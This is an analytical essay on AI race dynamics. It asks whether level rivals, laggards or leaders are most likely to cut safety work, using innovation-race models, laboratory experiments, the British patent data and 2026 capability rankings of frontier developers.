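# Where competing AI developers cut safety: level rivals, laggards and leaders

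## The question and the three possible answers

An AI race is a competition in which two or more developers each try to build more capable AI systems sooner than the others, because they expect whoever gets there first, or stays ahead, to gain profit or power that the others will not. Safety work takes time, staff and computing power that could otherwise go towards building those systems. A company that tests a new model for an extra month, or holds it back until a safeguard works, gives its rivals time to catch up or pull further ahead. Researchers have long expected racing developers to do less safety work than they would do alone. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first transformative AI, each with a reason to skimp on precautions to finish first. By November 2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of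 Frontier AI* (2026), an economic analysis of how fast AI companies advance, treated competitive underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism and focused on how large the effect is. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs figure of more than $7 trillion in spending on AI over five years, and points out that the leading companies must outpace their competitors to earn a profit on it.

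The claim that competition makes developers cut safety leaves open which developer cuts, and when. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft on races between states, noted that researchers had not adequately studied when competitive pressures are more or less severe, or how a competitor's position in the race affects the risks it takes. This matters for policy because a government that helps a second company catch up with the first makes matters worse if level rivals cut safety most, but may improve them if laggards do.

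One answer is that level rivals cut safety most. When two developers are nearly equal, a few weeks can decide which of them comes first, so each week saved on testing meaningfully raises a developer's chance of winning. Saving the same weeks matters little to a developer far ahead or far behind, because the outcome would be the same anyway. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* similarly finds that competitors who learn that they are close in capability may cut corners to win, while those who learn that they are far apart compete less.

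Others suspect the laggard, because it has little to lose. A developer that is behind and plays safe will probably stay behind, so a gamble that might put it in front can be attractive even if it would be foolish for a developer with a lead to protect. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race, and those who were lagging were more likely to choose the option called Unsafe. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rival states, the laggard gambles only if the rivals are highly adversarial and it is already fairly close to the leader. Otherwise it does not use the risky technology unless it catches up.

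There are arguments both ways about whether a secure leader will cut safety. A leader with no close rival may grow careless, since customers have no comparable product to switch to and no rival's higher standard makes its own look poor. But a lead also gives it time to do more testing without losing first place. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes a leader that does some of each. It races until its capabilities are a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. Pacing means holding capabilities back in this way so that safety work can keep up.

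Each of the three answers can be right in some settings, and much depends on whom an accident harms. A shared risk harms every competitor. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for instance, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A private risk harms only the developer that caused it. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a private risk: if the public discovers that a team has ignored precautions, nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing.

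How much a developer minds losing also matters. Armstrong and colleagues express this as enmity, a number *e* between 0 and 1. If winning safely is worth 1 to a developer and a disaster is worth 0, then a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *e*. A developer with zero enmity values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, while one with full enmity considers it as bad as a disaster. Finally, a laggard's temptation to cut safety depends on whether it can still win, because the added risk gains it nothing if it can't.

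### Leaders, laggards and the gap between them

The leader is the developer ahead in capability, and a laggard is a developer behind it that is still in the race. The gap is the difference in capability between the leader and the next rival. Rivals are level, or neck-and-neck, when their capabilities are equal or nearly equal.

How close developers must be to count as level is a matter of judgement. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives four companies' March 2026 scores on the Arena leaderboard, which rates models by human votes: Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. The ratings resemble those used in chess. Under the usual chess formula, the 22-point gap between first and fourth place means that voters would prefer the top model's answer about 53 times in 100, which seems close enough to call level.

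A gap has no natural unit, either. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into one capabilities index, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months. The choice of tests can change the measured gap. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, added or upgraded five of the nine tests in its index in October 2026, the open-weight gap went from 3 points to 12.

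Positions also change quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, but the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted little more than three months. A company can easily be leader, level rival and laggard within a year, so it is risky to treat any of these positions as fixed.

### Who is ahead in December 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, are close to level at the top, with Google behind them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index (O'Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 60. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks the top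 two the other way round. On its 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3%, Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%, and Google's best model came fifth with 10.9%. The two leaders tie at about 174 on Epoch AI's index (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*), and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also puts them at the top. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are further behind. In October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on Artificial Analysis's index, when the leading model had 58.

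A developer can lead on one measure and trail on another even among released models. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra topped Epoch AI's overall index and set a record in mathematics, but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. Commercial measures diverge further. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI. Yet ChatGPT remains dominant among consumers, with 1.2 billion weekly users by early November, according to company figures relayed in ClawBeat's *OpenAI: ChatGPT Search Is About 20% of Google's* (2026). That lead is shrinking too. In June, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported that consumers were increasingly choosing Google's Gemini.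 Even which companies count as being in the race can depend on the measure. Parekh calls it a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI, based on models, revenue and valuation. Pejic, writing eight days later and looking mainly at access to capital, uses the same phrase for Anthropic and Google.

Unreleased models are even harder to rank. OpenAI has published a chart of how well its base models predict text, where lower scores are better. By Parekh's reading of the chart, GPT-6.2 Astra scores about 0.76 and an unreleased internal model about 0.73. Each company computes this measure on its own data, so the scores cannot be used to tell whether OpenAI's internal model is ahead of Anthropic's. This makes safety cutting harder to study, because the gap that influences a launch date is presumably the one the developer's managers believe exists, and they know their own unreleased models but can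 only guess at their rivals'.

### What developers can cut, and what outsiders can see

A developer cuts safety when it does less testing, mitigation, security work or disclosure than it would without rivals. Nobody can observe what it would have done without rivals, so a hurried test is evidence of safety cutting but not proof. The developer might have hurried anyway, out of optimism or carelessness.

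A developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards in a system card. A safety framework contains the developer's own rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs at each level of capability.

| Form of safety cutting | What the developer does | What outsiders can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter tests | Gives staff or outside testers less time with a model before launch | Little, unless the developer or the testers disclose dates |
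| Fewer mitigations | Releases a model with weaker filters, refusals or monitoring | A good deal about filters and refusals, since users can probe them; little about monitoring |
| Weaker security | Spends less on protecting models and internal systems from theft or intrusion | Almost nothing until a breach becomes public |
| Looser thresholds | Rewrites its framework so that a safeguard becomes due later, or reads the old wording more generously | Changes to a published text, but seldom the judgements behind it |
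| Missing documents | Launches a model with a late, thin or absent system card | Nearly everything about timing and length, less about what the card omits |

Outsiders can learn a lot about a developer's mitigations, but they can easily misread what they find. When its safeguards flag a request, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, can pass it to an older model. Anthropic stated that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, while Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded it in about 8% of test tasks. The two figures are compatible because the tests contained many of the scientific questions that set off the safeguards. Kan and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra has weaker safety filters than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may have moved protection from the filters into the model rather than cut it, because the newer model itself refuses tasks that the older filters blocked.

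Kan and colleagues note that filters lower the overall scores of both Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same tests, because a blocked task counts as a failed one. A developer could therefore move up such a ranking by loosening its filters, without improving the underlying model.

Public evidence is heavily skewed towards safety cuts that are easy to see. A count of known cases will tend to overstate the share of missing documents and understate the share of weak security, because a missing system card leaves a dated public trace while a postponed security upgrade leaves none. Outsiders may also be able to see less than before, since Mills reports that less information is available about how new models arrive at their answers.

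### How much, how likely and how dangerous

Arguments about races often don't distinguish between how much one developer cuts safety, how likely that developer's system is to be the one that matters, and how large the total risk is. A laggard may cut safety more than anyone else and still add little to the total risk if its system is unlikely to be the one that matters.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a model by Armstrong and colleagues in which each developer's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. For example, in arbitrary units, a leader with capability 10 and safety 4 scores 6, so it loses to a laggard with capability 8 and safety 1, which scores 7. Cutting safety makes the laggard's system both more dangerous and more likely to win.

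As a made-up example, suppose the leader's system would have a 2% chance of causing a disaster and the laggard's, after heavier safety cuts, a 10% chance. If only the winner's system matters and the laggard has a 5% chance of winning, the total risk is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 10%, or 2.4%, and the cautious leader accounts for almost four fifths of it. If the laggard's chance of winning rises to 30%, the total risk rises to 4.4% and the laggard accounts for about two thirds. If instead both developers release their systems and either can independently cause the disaster, the total risk is 1 − 0.98 × 0.90, or 11.8%, even though neither system is riskier than before.

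Fudenberg and Koh instead assume that the risk depends on how far the most capable system, whoever owns it, has moved beyond what safety research can handle. A laggard can then race at full speed without directly adding to the danger until it reaches the front. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where a close and hostile laggard gambles, the shared risk even falls if that laggard catches up.

### What an equilibrium is

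Most of the formal work on races looks for an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no competitor gains by departing alone. For example, two neighbouring shops might be deciding whether to open on Sundays. If both stay closed, each earns 100 a week. If only one opens, it takes some of the other's customers and earns 110, while the other earns 85. If both open, they share much the same trade but pay extra wages, so each earns 95. Each shop earns more by opening, whether its neighbour stays closed (110 rather than 100) or opens (95 rather than 85). So both open, and both earn less than if they had stayed closed. This is an equilibrium because a shop that then closed alone would drop from 95 to 85.

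For an AI developer, the equivalent of opening on Sundays is skipping a month of testing. The shops are level, which keeps the example simple. When one developer leads and the other lags, their payoffs differ, and in equilibrium one may cut a great deal of safety work and the other hardly any.

There can also be more than one equilibrium. Suppose Sunday wages rise, so that a shop opening alone earns 98 and two open shops earn 90 each. An owner now earns more by staying closed if the neighbour is closed (100 rather than 98), but still earns more by opening if the neighbour is open (90 rather than 85). Both patterns can last, and which one occurs depends on what each owner expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh find the same structure in their AI race. Racing is an equilibrium but lasting restraint is not when the danger of disaster is low, while only restraint is an equilibrium when the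 danger is high. At intermediate levels either can persist, so two developers facing identical risks and profits might race or hold back.

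## How innovation effort changes with the gap

Long before anyone modelled safety in AI races, economists asked whether competition makes firms innovate more or less. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) reviews two classic answers. Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1943 that competition weakens the incentive to innovate, because rivals soon compete away the profit from a new product. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1962 that a monopolist can have less incentive to innovate than a competitive firm, because an innovation would partly replace the high profits the monopolist already earns.

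Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, built a model in which competition can either increase or reduce innovation effort, depending on the gap between rivals. Fiercer competition makes level firms try harder to get ahead and laggards try less hard to catch up. The model is useful for thinking about AI races because it gives an exact amount of effort for each position, and because researchers have since tested its predictions against real firms and in the laboratory.

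### A race of single steps

The model contains many industries, each with two firms. Every innovation moves a firm's technology up one step, which lowers its production costs. No firm can be more than one step ahead, because if a leader innovates again, the laggard automatically learns the leader's previous technology. An industry is therefore either level or has a leader one step ahead of a laggard.

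A leader earns a profit of *P* per unit of time. The laggard earns nothing, because the leader can undercut its price. Level firms earn (1 − *D*)*P* each, where *D* measures how hard they compete and runs from 0.5 to 1. At 0.5 they collude perfectly and split *P*, and at 1 they cut prices until neither makes a profit. Firms collude only when they are level, so *D* has no effect on what a leader or a laggard currently earns.

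Each firm chooses its research effort, *n*, the rate at which it innovates. A firm with *n* = 0.5 takes a step every two units of time on average. Effort costs *n*²/2, so innovating twice as fast costs four times as much. A laggard can also copy the leader's technology for free at rate *h*, so it catches up at rate *n* + *h*.

The leader makes no effort because, under the one-step limit, a second innovation would gain it nothing. This is a result of the model's assumption, not a finding about how leaders behave. Griffith and Van Reenen describe a good reason for leaders to keep innovating, from a 1982 argument by Richard Gilbert and David Newbery. A monopolist will pay more for an innovation than a newcomer would, because two competing firms earn less in total than one monopolist does. The monopolist therefore has a motive for preemption, or moving early so that a rival cannot move first.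 Griffith and Van Reenen also cite their earlier work with Richard Blundell, which found that British firms with larger market shares tended to innovate more than others in the same industry. A large market share is not the same as a technological lead, but this finding gives little reason to think that leaders stop innovating.

### What a firm gains by moving up

A firm raises its effort until the marginal cost equals the marginal gain. When effort *n* costs *n*²/2, its marginal cost is *n*. A level firm's effort, *n*₀, therefore equals the value it would gain by becoming the leader, and a laggard's effort, *n*₁, equals the value it would gain by drawing level.

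Aghion and colleagues solve the model for firms that are very patient, so that they barely discount future profits. In the long run such a firm will pass through every position, so the three positions must bring in the same income per unit of time once the expected gains and losses from changing position are included. Those incomes are:

- Leader: *P* − (*n*₁ + *h*)*n*₀. It earns *P*, but the laggard may catch up and wipe out a lead worth *n*₀.
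- Level firm: (1 − *D*)*P* + *n*₀²/2 − *n*₀*n*₁. It earns the level profit and has a chance of pulling ahead, worth *n*₀²/2 after research costs, but its rival may pull ahead first.
- Laggard: *n*₁²/2 + *hn*₁. It earns nothing now and has only the chance of catching up, by research or by copying.

Setting the first two equal gives *n*₀²/2 + *hn*₀ = *DP*, and so

*n*₀ = √(*h*² + 2*DP*) − *h*.

Setting the last two equal gives *n*₁²/2 + (*h* + *n*₀)*n*₁ = (1 − *D*)*P* + *n*₀²/2, and so

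*n*₁ = √(*h*² + *n*₀² + 2*P*) − (*h* + *n*₀).

A level firm's effort rises with *D*. Stronger competition lowers the profit from staying level but leaves the leader's profit unchanged, so the firm gains more by getting ahead. This is the escape-competition effect. A laggard's effort falls with *D* because it would earn less after catching up. This is the discouragement effect, which Aghion and colleagues call the Schumpeterian effect.

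A laggard's second reason to catch up is that, once level, it can try to pull ahead. Fiercer competition makes that chance (the *n*₀²/2 in its equation) worth more. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014) call this the anticipated escape-competition effect in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*. In the formulas above, it reduces the discouraging effect of competition on laggards but never cancels it.

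According to the formulas, a level firm makes more effort than a laggard at every value of *D*, and a leader makes none.

### Where the inverted U comes from

The table gives the results for perfect collusion, moderate competition and the fiercest competition the model allows, with *P* = 1 and *h* = 0.4.

| | *D* = 0.5 | *D* = 0.7 | *D* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level firm's effort | 0.68 | 0.85 | 1.07 |
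| Laggard's effort | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Average time an industry stays level | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Average time it stays unlevel | 1.06 | 1.18 | 1.34 |
| Share of industries that are level | 41% | 33% | 26% |
| Total innovation (steps per unit of time) | 1.11 | 1.13 | 1.11 |

From the first column to the last, a level firm's effort rises by more than half and a laggard's falls by about a third. When *D* = 1, catching up brings no immediate profit, so the laggard makes an effort only for the chance of taking the lead later.

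As competition increases, total innovation rises and then falls, which is the inverted U of the paper's subtitle. This happens because each industry alternates between level and unlevel. It stays level until one of the two firms pulls ahead, then unlevel until the laggard catches up. Each cycle takes two steps, so shorter cycles mean more innovation. More competition shortens the level part and lengthens the unlevel part. As *D* goes from 0.5 to 0.7, the level part shrinks by 0.15 and the unlevel part grows by only 0.12, so cycles get shorter. From 0.7 to 1, the level part shrinks by another 0.12 but the unlevel part grows by 0.16, so cycles get longer.

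Total innovation peaks where *n*₀ = √((*h*² + 2*P*)/3), or about 0.85 in the example, and exactly a third of industries are level at that point. More competition raises total innovation when more than a third of industries are level and lowers it when fewer are.

Total innovation follows an inverted U as competition increases only if copying is neither too hard nor too easy. With *P* = 1, *h*, the ease of copying, must lie between about 0.19 and 0.66. Below that range, fewer than a third of industries are level even under perfect collusion, and total innovation falls steadily as competition increases. Above it, total innovation rises steadily.

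The hump is also very shallow in this example, where total innovation varies by only about 2%. Half of the steps in that total are laggards catching up, some of them by free copying, so the best technology in each industry advances at half the total rate. The first two rows of the table matter much more than the last for judging which competitor tries hardest.

### British patents and a disputed curve

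Aghion and colleagues tested the model on 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by the average number of US patents per firm, giving more weight to those that later patents cited more often, and competition by how low each industry's profit margins were. This gave them 354 observations, each for one industry in one year.

Patenting rose with competition and then fell, and the fitted curve peaked at an average profit margin of about 5%, close to that of the median industry. This correlation could mislead because innovation also changes competition, for instance when a successful innovator drives out its rivals. The team therefore used policy changes that had altered competition for other reasons: privatisations under Margaret Thatcher, the European single market, and remedies after investigations by the Monopolies and Mergers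 Commission. This barely changed the curve, which also kept its shape when the team used research spending instead of patents, but that sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

They also measured the gap directly, as how far each industry's firms were, on average, behind its most productive firm. Gaps were wider where competition was fiercer, as the model predicts. Industries with small gaps had more patents at any given level of competition, and their inverted U was steeper. This is the British evidence most relevant to races, although we cannot tell from industry averages whether the extra patents came from level firms, leaders or laggards.

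The paper drew fresh attention when two of its authors, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, shared half of the 2025 economics prize, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences announced in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025* (2025). The statistician Andrew Gelman then reanalysed the data in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"* (2025). The original paper had relied mainly on a quadratic curve, which must eventually fall if its rise slows. Gelman used a curve that could also level off without falling, and still found a probability of over 99% that patenting rises and then falls.

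But Gelman found this only by assuming that the curve has the same shape in every industry. The data are too sparse to fit a separate curve to each one. Aghion and colleagues had reported that the four most innovative industries each showed "part or all of an inverted-U shape". This is weak support, because a line that only rises counts as part of an inverted U. In *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation* (2025), Gelman also doubts that changes in an industry's patents over time are a good measure of changes in its innovation. The data include few observations at high levels of competition, so the downturn depends on how a couple of industries' patents were counted. The sample is also odd because, apart from large research spenders, it includes only firms whose names begin with A to L.

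The result also depends on the period studied. Correa (2012), in *Innovation and competition*, found a break in the same data in the early 1980s. Innovation rose with competition from 1973 to 1982, but the two had no relationship from 1983 to 1994. Griffith and Van Reenen note that the break coincides with the creation in 1982 of a US appeals court that hears patent cases. The break may therefore have more to do with patent law than with competition.

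### What happened in other countries

*Competition and Innovation* (Hashmi, 2013) repeated the test on listed US manufacturers. It used exchange-rate movements, which change the price of imports, to isolate changes in competition that innovation had not caused. More competition was associated with slightly less innovation, and there was no inverted U.

Hashmi reconciled the British and American results by changing the model so that a leader could get more than one step ahead. The new version can produce either an inverted U or a steady decline, depending on how close firms are in technology. This explains the results only if British industries were more level than American ones, and Hashmi found some evidence that they were. In the simpler model too, competition reduces total innovation if too few industries are level. Hashmi also accepted that the results might differ just because the data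 and samples did.

That caution seems justified, because even studies of the same country disagree. In *Competition & Innovation*, Correa Allamand and Ornaghi (2014) also studied US manufacturing. Using both patents and productivity, they found that technology advanced faster in more competitive industries. Cincera, Ince and Santos (2019) did find an inverted U among the companies that spent the most on research worldwide between 2007 and 2016.

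Griffith and Van Reenen list further studies that support the inverted U in South Africa, Switzerland, the Netherlands and France, and others that cast doubt on it in Sweden and Japan. They judge that it has held up "reasonably well", though the relationship is positive more often than negative. That pattern gives only limited support to the falling half of the curve. Griffith also co-wrote the 2005 paper, so the judgement is not independent.

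Beneito, Rochina-Barrachina and Sanchis found that competition and innovation rose together in Spain, and explained this by adding the threat of bankruptcy to the 2005 model. A laggard that could go bankrupt has a reason to innovate even if catching up would bring little profit, because it needs to survive. In the original model, a laggard can stay behind forever without risking bankruptcy, so the model probably exaggerates how easily competition discourages laggards from innovating.

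The model can produce a rise, a fall or a hump, so these mixed results don't refute it or do much to confirm it. A better test is to put people in each position and measure how much effort they make.

### Putting people in each position

Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues did this in two experiments at ETH Zurich, mostly with students. Each pair of participants played a simplified version of the step-by-step race. In each round, one player could buy a chance of between 0% and 80% of moving up a step. A 30% chance cost 54 points and an 80% chance cost 384, while a leader earned 200 points a round. Laggards earned nothing but got an extra 30 percentage points of chance free, to represent copying. Level players earned 100 points each when there was no competition (*D* = 0.5) and nothing under full competition (*D* = 1).

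The first experiment had 86 participants. Before each game, every participant chose how much to invest if they began level and how much if they began as a laggard, and the computer then assigned the positions at random. Random assignment matters because real firms do not become leaders or laggards by chance. A firm may be behind because it was never much good at research, in which case its low effort is weak evidence of how being behind affects a firm. Each game had either a 10% or an 80% chance of ending after each round, so some players could expect a long game and others a short one.

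In long games, level players invested about 10 percentage points more under full competition than without competition (a 35% increase), and in short games they invested 6 points more (28%). Laggards invested 6 points less under full competition in long games (a 20% decrease) and 11 points less in short games (42%). All four differences were statistically significant.

The larger fall in short games fits the model. A laggard in a long game can hope to catch up and then pull ahead, but in a short game it probably won't have time. The model also predicts a stronger escape-competition effect in long games. The observed difference was in that direction, but it was too small to rule out chance.

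These changes also give a rough estimate of how much players invested in each position. Under full competition in long games, level players invested enough for about a 38% chance of innovating, and laggards enough for about 24%. Without competition, the figures were about 28% and 30%, so level players tried harder than laggards only when they had competition to escape. This differs a little from the formulas, in which a level firm always tries harder.

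Laggards also invested more than profit alone can explain. In a short game under full competition, catching up earned a laggard nothing in that round, and there was an 80% chance that no other round would follow. Laggards therefore had little to gain from spending points on a chance to catch up, yet on average they bought a chance of about 15%. Perhaps they disliked being behind, or misjudged how long the game would last.

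The second experiment added an intermediate level of competition and had 118 participants play games of 50 rounds. All pairs started level, and the two players took turns to invest. With each increase of 0.25 in *D*, the share of rounds in which a pair was level fell by about 5 percentage points, as the model predicts. Total innovation did not follow an inverted U as competition increased. The leading player reached an average technology level of 11.7 without competition, 12.2 with intermediate competition and 13.5 with full competition.

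A steady rise is compatible with the model, which produces one when copying is easy enough. The rules also differed from the model's, because leaders in the long games could invest and get further ahead. The experiments tested only three levels of competition, so a shallow peak like the one in the table above would have been easy to miss. They are therefore good evidence for the escape-competition and discouragement effects, at least among students playing for around 40 Swiss francs, but they do not show that total innovation ever falls when competition increases.

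### Effort without safety

In the step-by-step model, a firm can innovate faster only by spending more on research, which can't cause an accident. An AI developer can also speed up by cutting safety. The escape-competition effect gives level developers a strong reason to hurry, but whether they cut safety to do so depends on what they gain by skipping tests and who bears the losses from an accident, neither of which the model includes.

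The inverted U plots innovation against the intensity of competition, *D*, not against the gap between firms, so it doesn't show that innovation peaks when one firm is moderately far ahead. If two AI developers with equally good models start a price war, *D* rises and the gap stays at zero. If one of them then falls a year behind, the gap widens, but *D* need not change, because it describes only how hard the two would compete if they were level.

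The model allows only two gaps, zero steps or one step, so it represents a laggard one month behind the same way as one two years behind. It also has no finish line, so a laggard that fails to catch up can always try again.

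## When a small lead ends a race, and when it does not

A leader need not worry about a laggard that has given up. In the step-by-step model, a laggard never gives up, because it can always try again. A race for a single prize can end much sooner, and under some conditions even the smallest lead makes a rival quit.

### A head start of any size

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models two firms researching the same invention, one of which started slightly earlier. The first to succeed gets a patent and the other gets nothing. Each firm pays a fixed cost for every month of research, and its chance of success each month grows with its experience. A firm researching alone would expect to profit, but if both kept going until one succeeded, both would expect to lose money.

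With enough experience, a firm would expect to profit from staying in the race even if its rival never quit. The leader reaches that point first. The laggard then cannot drive the leader out and still expects a loss, so it has to quit. Because the laggard can foresee this, it has no reason to pay for research in the meantime and quits at the start, even if the leader is only one day ahead.

This is the most extreme form of preemption. The laggard quits, even though its chance of making the discovery may be almost as good as the leader's, because it can never overtake a leader that keeps working. The argument fails if the prize is large enough for both firms to profit from racing to the end, since neither then has to quit.

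*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) presents a related model in which the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Competition affects the winner's behaviour only in the first stage, if at all. Which firm wins depends partly on how much each firm values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress.

### How a laggard stays in the race

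The laggard's position improves if it can leapfrog, or jump ahead of the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways this can happen.

One way to keep a small lead from ending the race is to split the research into two stages, a preliminary invention and then a patentable design. Completing the first stage depends partly on luck, so a laggard can get there first, and the former leader may then quit. That possibility can keep a laggard in the race, though not always for long. Once the leader has built up enough experience in the first stage, it will carry on even if the laggard makes the preliminary invention first, so a laggard that hasn't made it by then may give up.

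The other way is for progress to be hidden for a while. Suppose each firm learns its rival's move only at the end of each period. In each period, a firm can do nothing, coast (take one step towards the invention) or sprint (take two steps, at more than twice the cost). A laggard one step behind can then draw level before the leader notices.

As an example, let the patent be worth 20, coasting cost 1 and sprinting cost 4. The leader needs one more step and the laggard needs two. If both finish in the same period, the firm that has gone further wins, and an exact tie gives each an even chance. Their expected profits from here on are:

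| | Leader coasts | Leader sprints |
|---|---|---|
| Laggard sprints | Laggard 6, leader 9 | Laggard −4, leader 16 |
| Laggard quits | Laggard 0, leader 19 | Laggard 0, leader 16 |

In equilibrium, each firm randomizes between its two choices. If the leader always coasted, the laggard would sprint, and the leader would then do better to sprint too. But if the leader always sprinted, the laggard would quit, and the leader would then do better to coast. The leader coasts with probability 0.4, so that sprinting earns the laggard 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 4 = 0 on average, the same as quitting. The laggard quits with probability 0.7, so that coasting earns the leader 0.7 × 19 + 0.3 × 9 = 16 on average, the same as sprinting.

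The laggard forces a tie in only 12% of such races (0.3 × 0.4) and wins half of those, or 6%. Even with so little chance of winning, it pushes the leader to sprint 60% of the time.

A laggard two steps behind puts no pressure on the leader. Suppose the leader needs two more steps and the laggard four. If the laggard sprinted, it would spend 4 and end up at best one step behind, which the example above showed is worth nothing on average. It therefore quits, and the leader finishes without sprinting. No prize, however large, would change this, because being one step behind would still be worth nothing on average.

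The faster firms learn about each other's progress, the smaller the lead that ends the race. If they find out twice as often, a laggard stays in only if it is within half a step of the leader. If they find out immediately, any lead ends the race. Fudenberg and colleagues caution that a laggard's position can have some value when discovery is uncertain enough and firms learn about each other's progress slowly enough. Delays in learning about rivals also prolong the race in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a model in which further development could cause a disaster that ruins every firm. Firms there may race for ever if they are slow to learn that a rival has stopped.

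### Who works harder

In the example, one firm often drops out. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) studies how hard firms work while both are still racing and luck affects their progress. Its main model resembles a tug-of-war, in which only the gap between the firms matters. The leader works harder than the laggard, and both work harder as the gap narrows. The same holds, under certain conditions, in a second model that tracks each firm's progress separately.

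Rasmusen (1989), in *A Theory of Rivalry*, found the same pattern in a simpler model and explained it intuitively. Suppose finishing ahead is worth 10, finishing level 5 and finishing behind 0, and there is time for only one more change of position. A level firm could finish ahead or behind, so it has 10 at stake. Once one firm leads, the leader can at worst be caught and the laggard can at best catch up, so each has only 5 at stake.

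With more rounds to come, the leader also has more reason to work than the laggard. By staying ahead, it avoids the costly contest between level firms. A laggard that catches up has to go through that contest, so it gains less from catching up than the leader gains from staying ahead.

Rasmusen abandoned the paper and noted a flaw in the proof for longer races, but the argument for two rounds does not depend on that proof. Laggards stay in the race if they can sometimes jump straight into the lead. Effort still peaks when the firms are level, but the peak is lower. If a laggard could always jump into the lead, 10 would be at stake in every position, and both firms would work equally hard whatever the gap.

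Laboratory results are mixed. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, had 94 people in Montreal play a version of the hidden-progress race in which each player got a free extra step whenever both invested. Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time. Level players chose to take about 1.7 steps a round, leaders 1.5 and laggards 0.9. This order matches the theory, but the laggards' effort looks high, because in theory anyone two or more steps behind should quit. Kassab and Xie also report that leaders did not invest more than laggards in a 2002 experiment by Daniel Zizzo, which was based on Harris and Vickers's 1987 model.

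### Two models that break the pattern

*A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (Hörner, 2004) models a race with no finish line, in which two firms keep innovating and the gap between them is the difference in how many innovations each has made. Competition is generally not fiercest when the firms are closest. Once the leader is far enough ahead, it invests to get out of its rival's reach and make its lead last. The laggard invests to retake the lead and to keep the gap from growing so large that it can no longer compete.

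People may not behave this way even when a race has no end. In *Understanding Perpetual R and D Races*, Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2008) ran an experiment on such races. Participants invested most when they were close together, although one player usually ended up with an entrenched lead. In theory, small changes in the set-up determine whether competition lasts or one firm becomes entrenched, so applying any one of these models to a real industry is risky.

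In Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, there is a finish line, but the laggard can work harder than the leader. A firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment is proportional to

λ*u* + γ*z*^ψ,

where *u* is its current research effort, *z* is the knowledge it has accumulated, and λ and γ set how much each of them counts. A firm with a lot of knowledge has a good chance of success even if it does little new research, so it can afford to ease off. A laggard cannot.

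The result depends on ψ, which determines whether each extra unit of knowledge helps as much as the last. Doraszelski solved the model numerically for 1,458 combinations of assumptions. When ψ = 1, every unit helps equally, and the laggard always spends more than the leader. For a given total of knowledge, the two firms together spend least when they are level. When ψ = 2, each unit helps more than the last, and a laggard may spend less than the leader until it has built up some knowledge. In 74% of these cases, firms compete hardest when they are level.

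The laggard remains less likely to win even when it works harder. In one example with ψ = 1, the leader starts with one and a half times the knowledge that firms settle at in the long run, and the laggard starts with none. The laggard has a 14% chance of winning if the race ends almost immediately, and its extra spending raises that to 28% over the whole race. The leader can ease off because it loses relatively little by doing so. Doraszelski also cites studies of high-end computers and disk drives in which firms that had fallen behind tried harder to catch up.

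### Which conditions hold for AI developers

The AI race has no obvious finish line. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, describes open-weight models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. This seems closer to Hörner's race than to a race for one patent. But if developers believe that the first company to reach some level of capability will gain a permanent advantage, they will behave as though there were a finish line.

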